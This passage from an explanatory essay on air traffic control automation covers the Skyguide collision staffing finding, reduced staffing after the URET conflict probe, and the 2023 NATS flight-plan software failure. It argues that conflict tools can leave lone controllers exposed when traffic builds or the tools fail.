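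FlightGlobal also reports that the BFU criticised Skyguide rather than the controller, who was working alone at a job that needed at least two people. A forecast of aircraft numbers would probably not have flagged his sector, because night traffic was light. The difficulty came from the second workstation, the missing visual warning and the telephones that were not working. With the warning, he would probably have noticed the conflict sooner, but the investigation cannot establish what he would then have done.

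In both collisions, a controller was doing two jobs while qualified colleagues were on a break. Supervisors take the second person away when the work looks light, and they staffed more American sectors with one controller after the URET conflict probe came into use. A tool that further reduces work in quiet periods could therefore leave a controller alone more often, with nobody to help when traffic builds or the tool stops working.

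### When the planning system stops

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for British airspace stopped working. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* traces the failure to a single plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, which the software could not handle. The main system went into maintenance mode, and the backup, which ran the same software, failed on the same plan. Staff at NATS then had to process plans by hand.

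Radar and radios still worked, so controllers could keep separating the aircraft already flying. The work that returned to people was mostly typing and checking. To use invented numbers, if airlines file 300 plans an hour and staff can enter 60, four-fifths of the flights have to wait. NATS restricted traffic, and airlines delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights, according to the regulator's first statement, *Regulator to launch independent review of NATS technical failure*. The restrictions protected controllers from overload, but passengers bore most of the disruption.

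NATS could do this because it had about four hours of flight plans in store when the software failed. A controller whose conflict tool stops has minutes at most, and the aircraft already in the sector cannot wait on the ground. If the centre has raised its traffic limits because of the tool, the controller will also have more aircraft to handle alone than under the old limits. In laboratory experiments, students solved conflicts more slowly after software that had been solving them failed.
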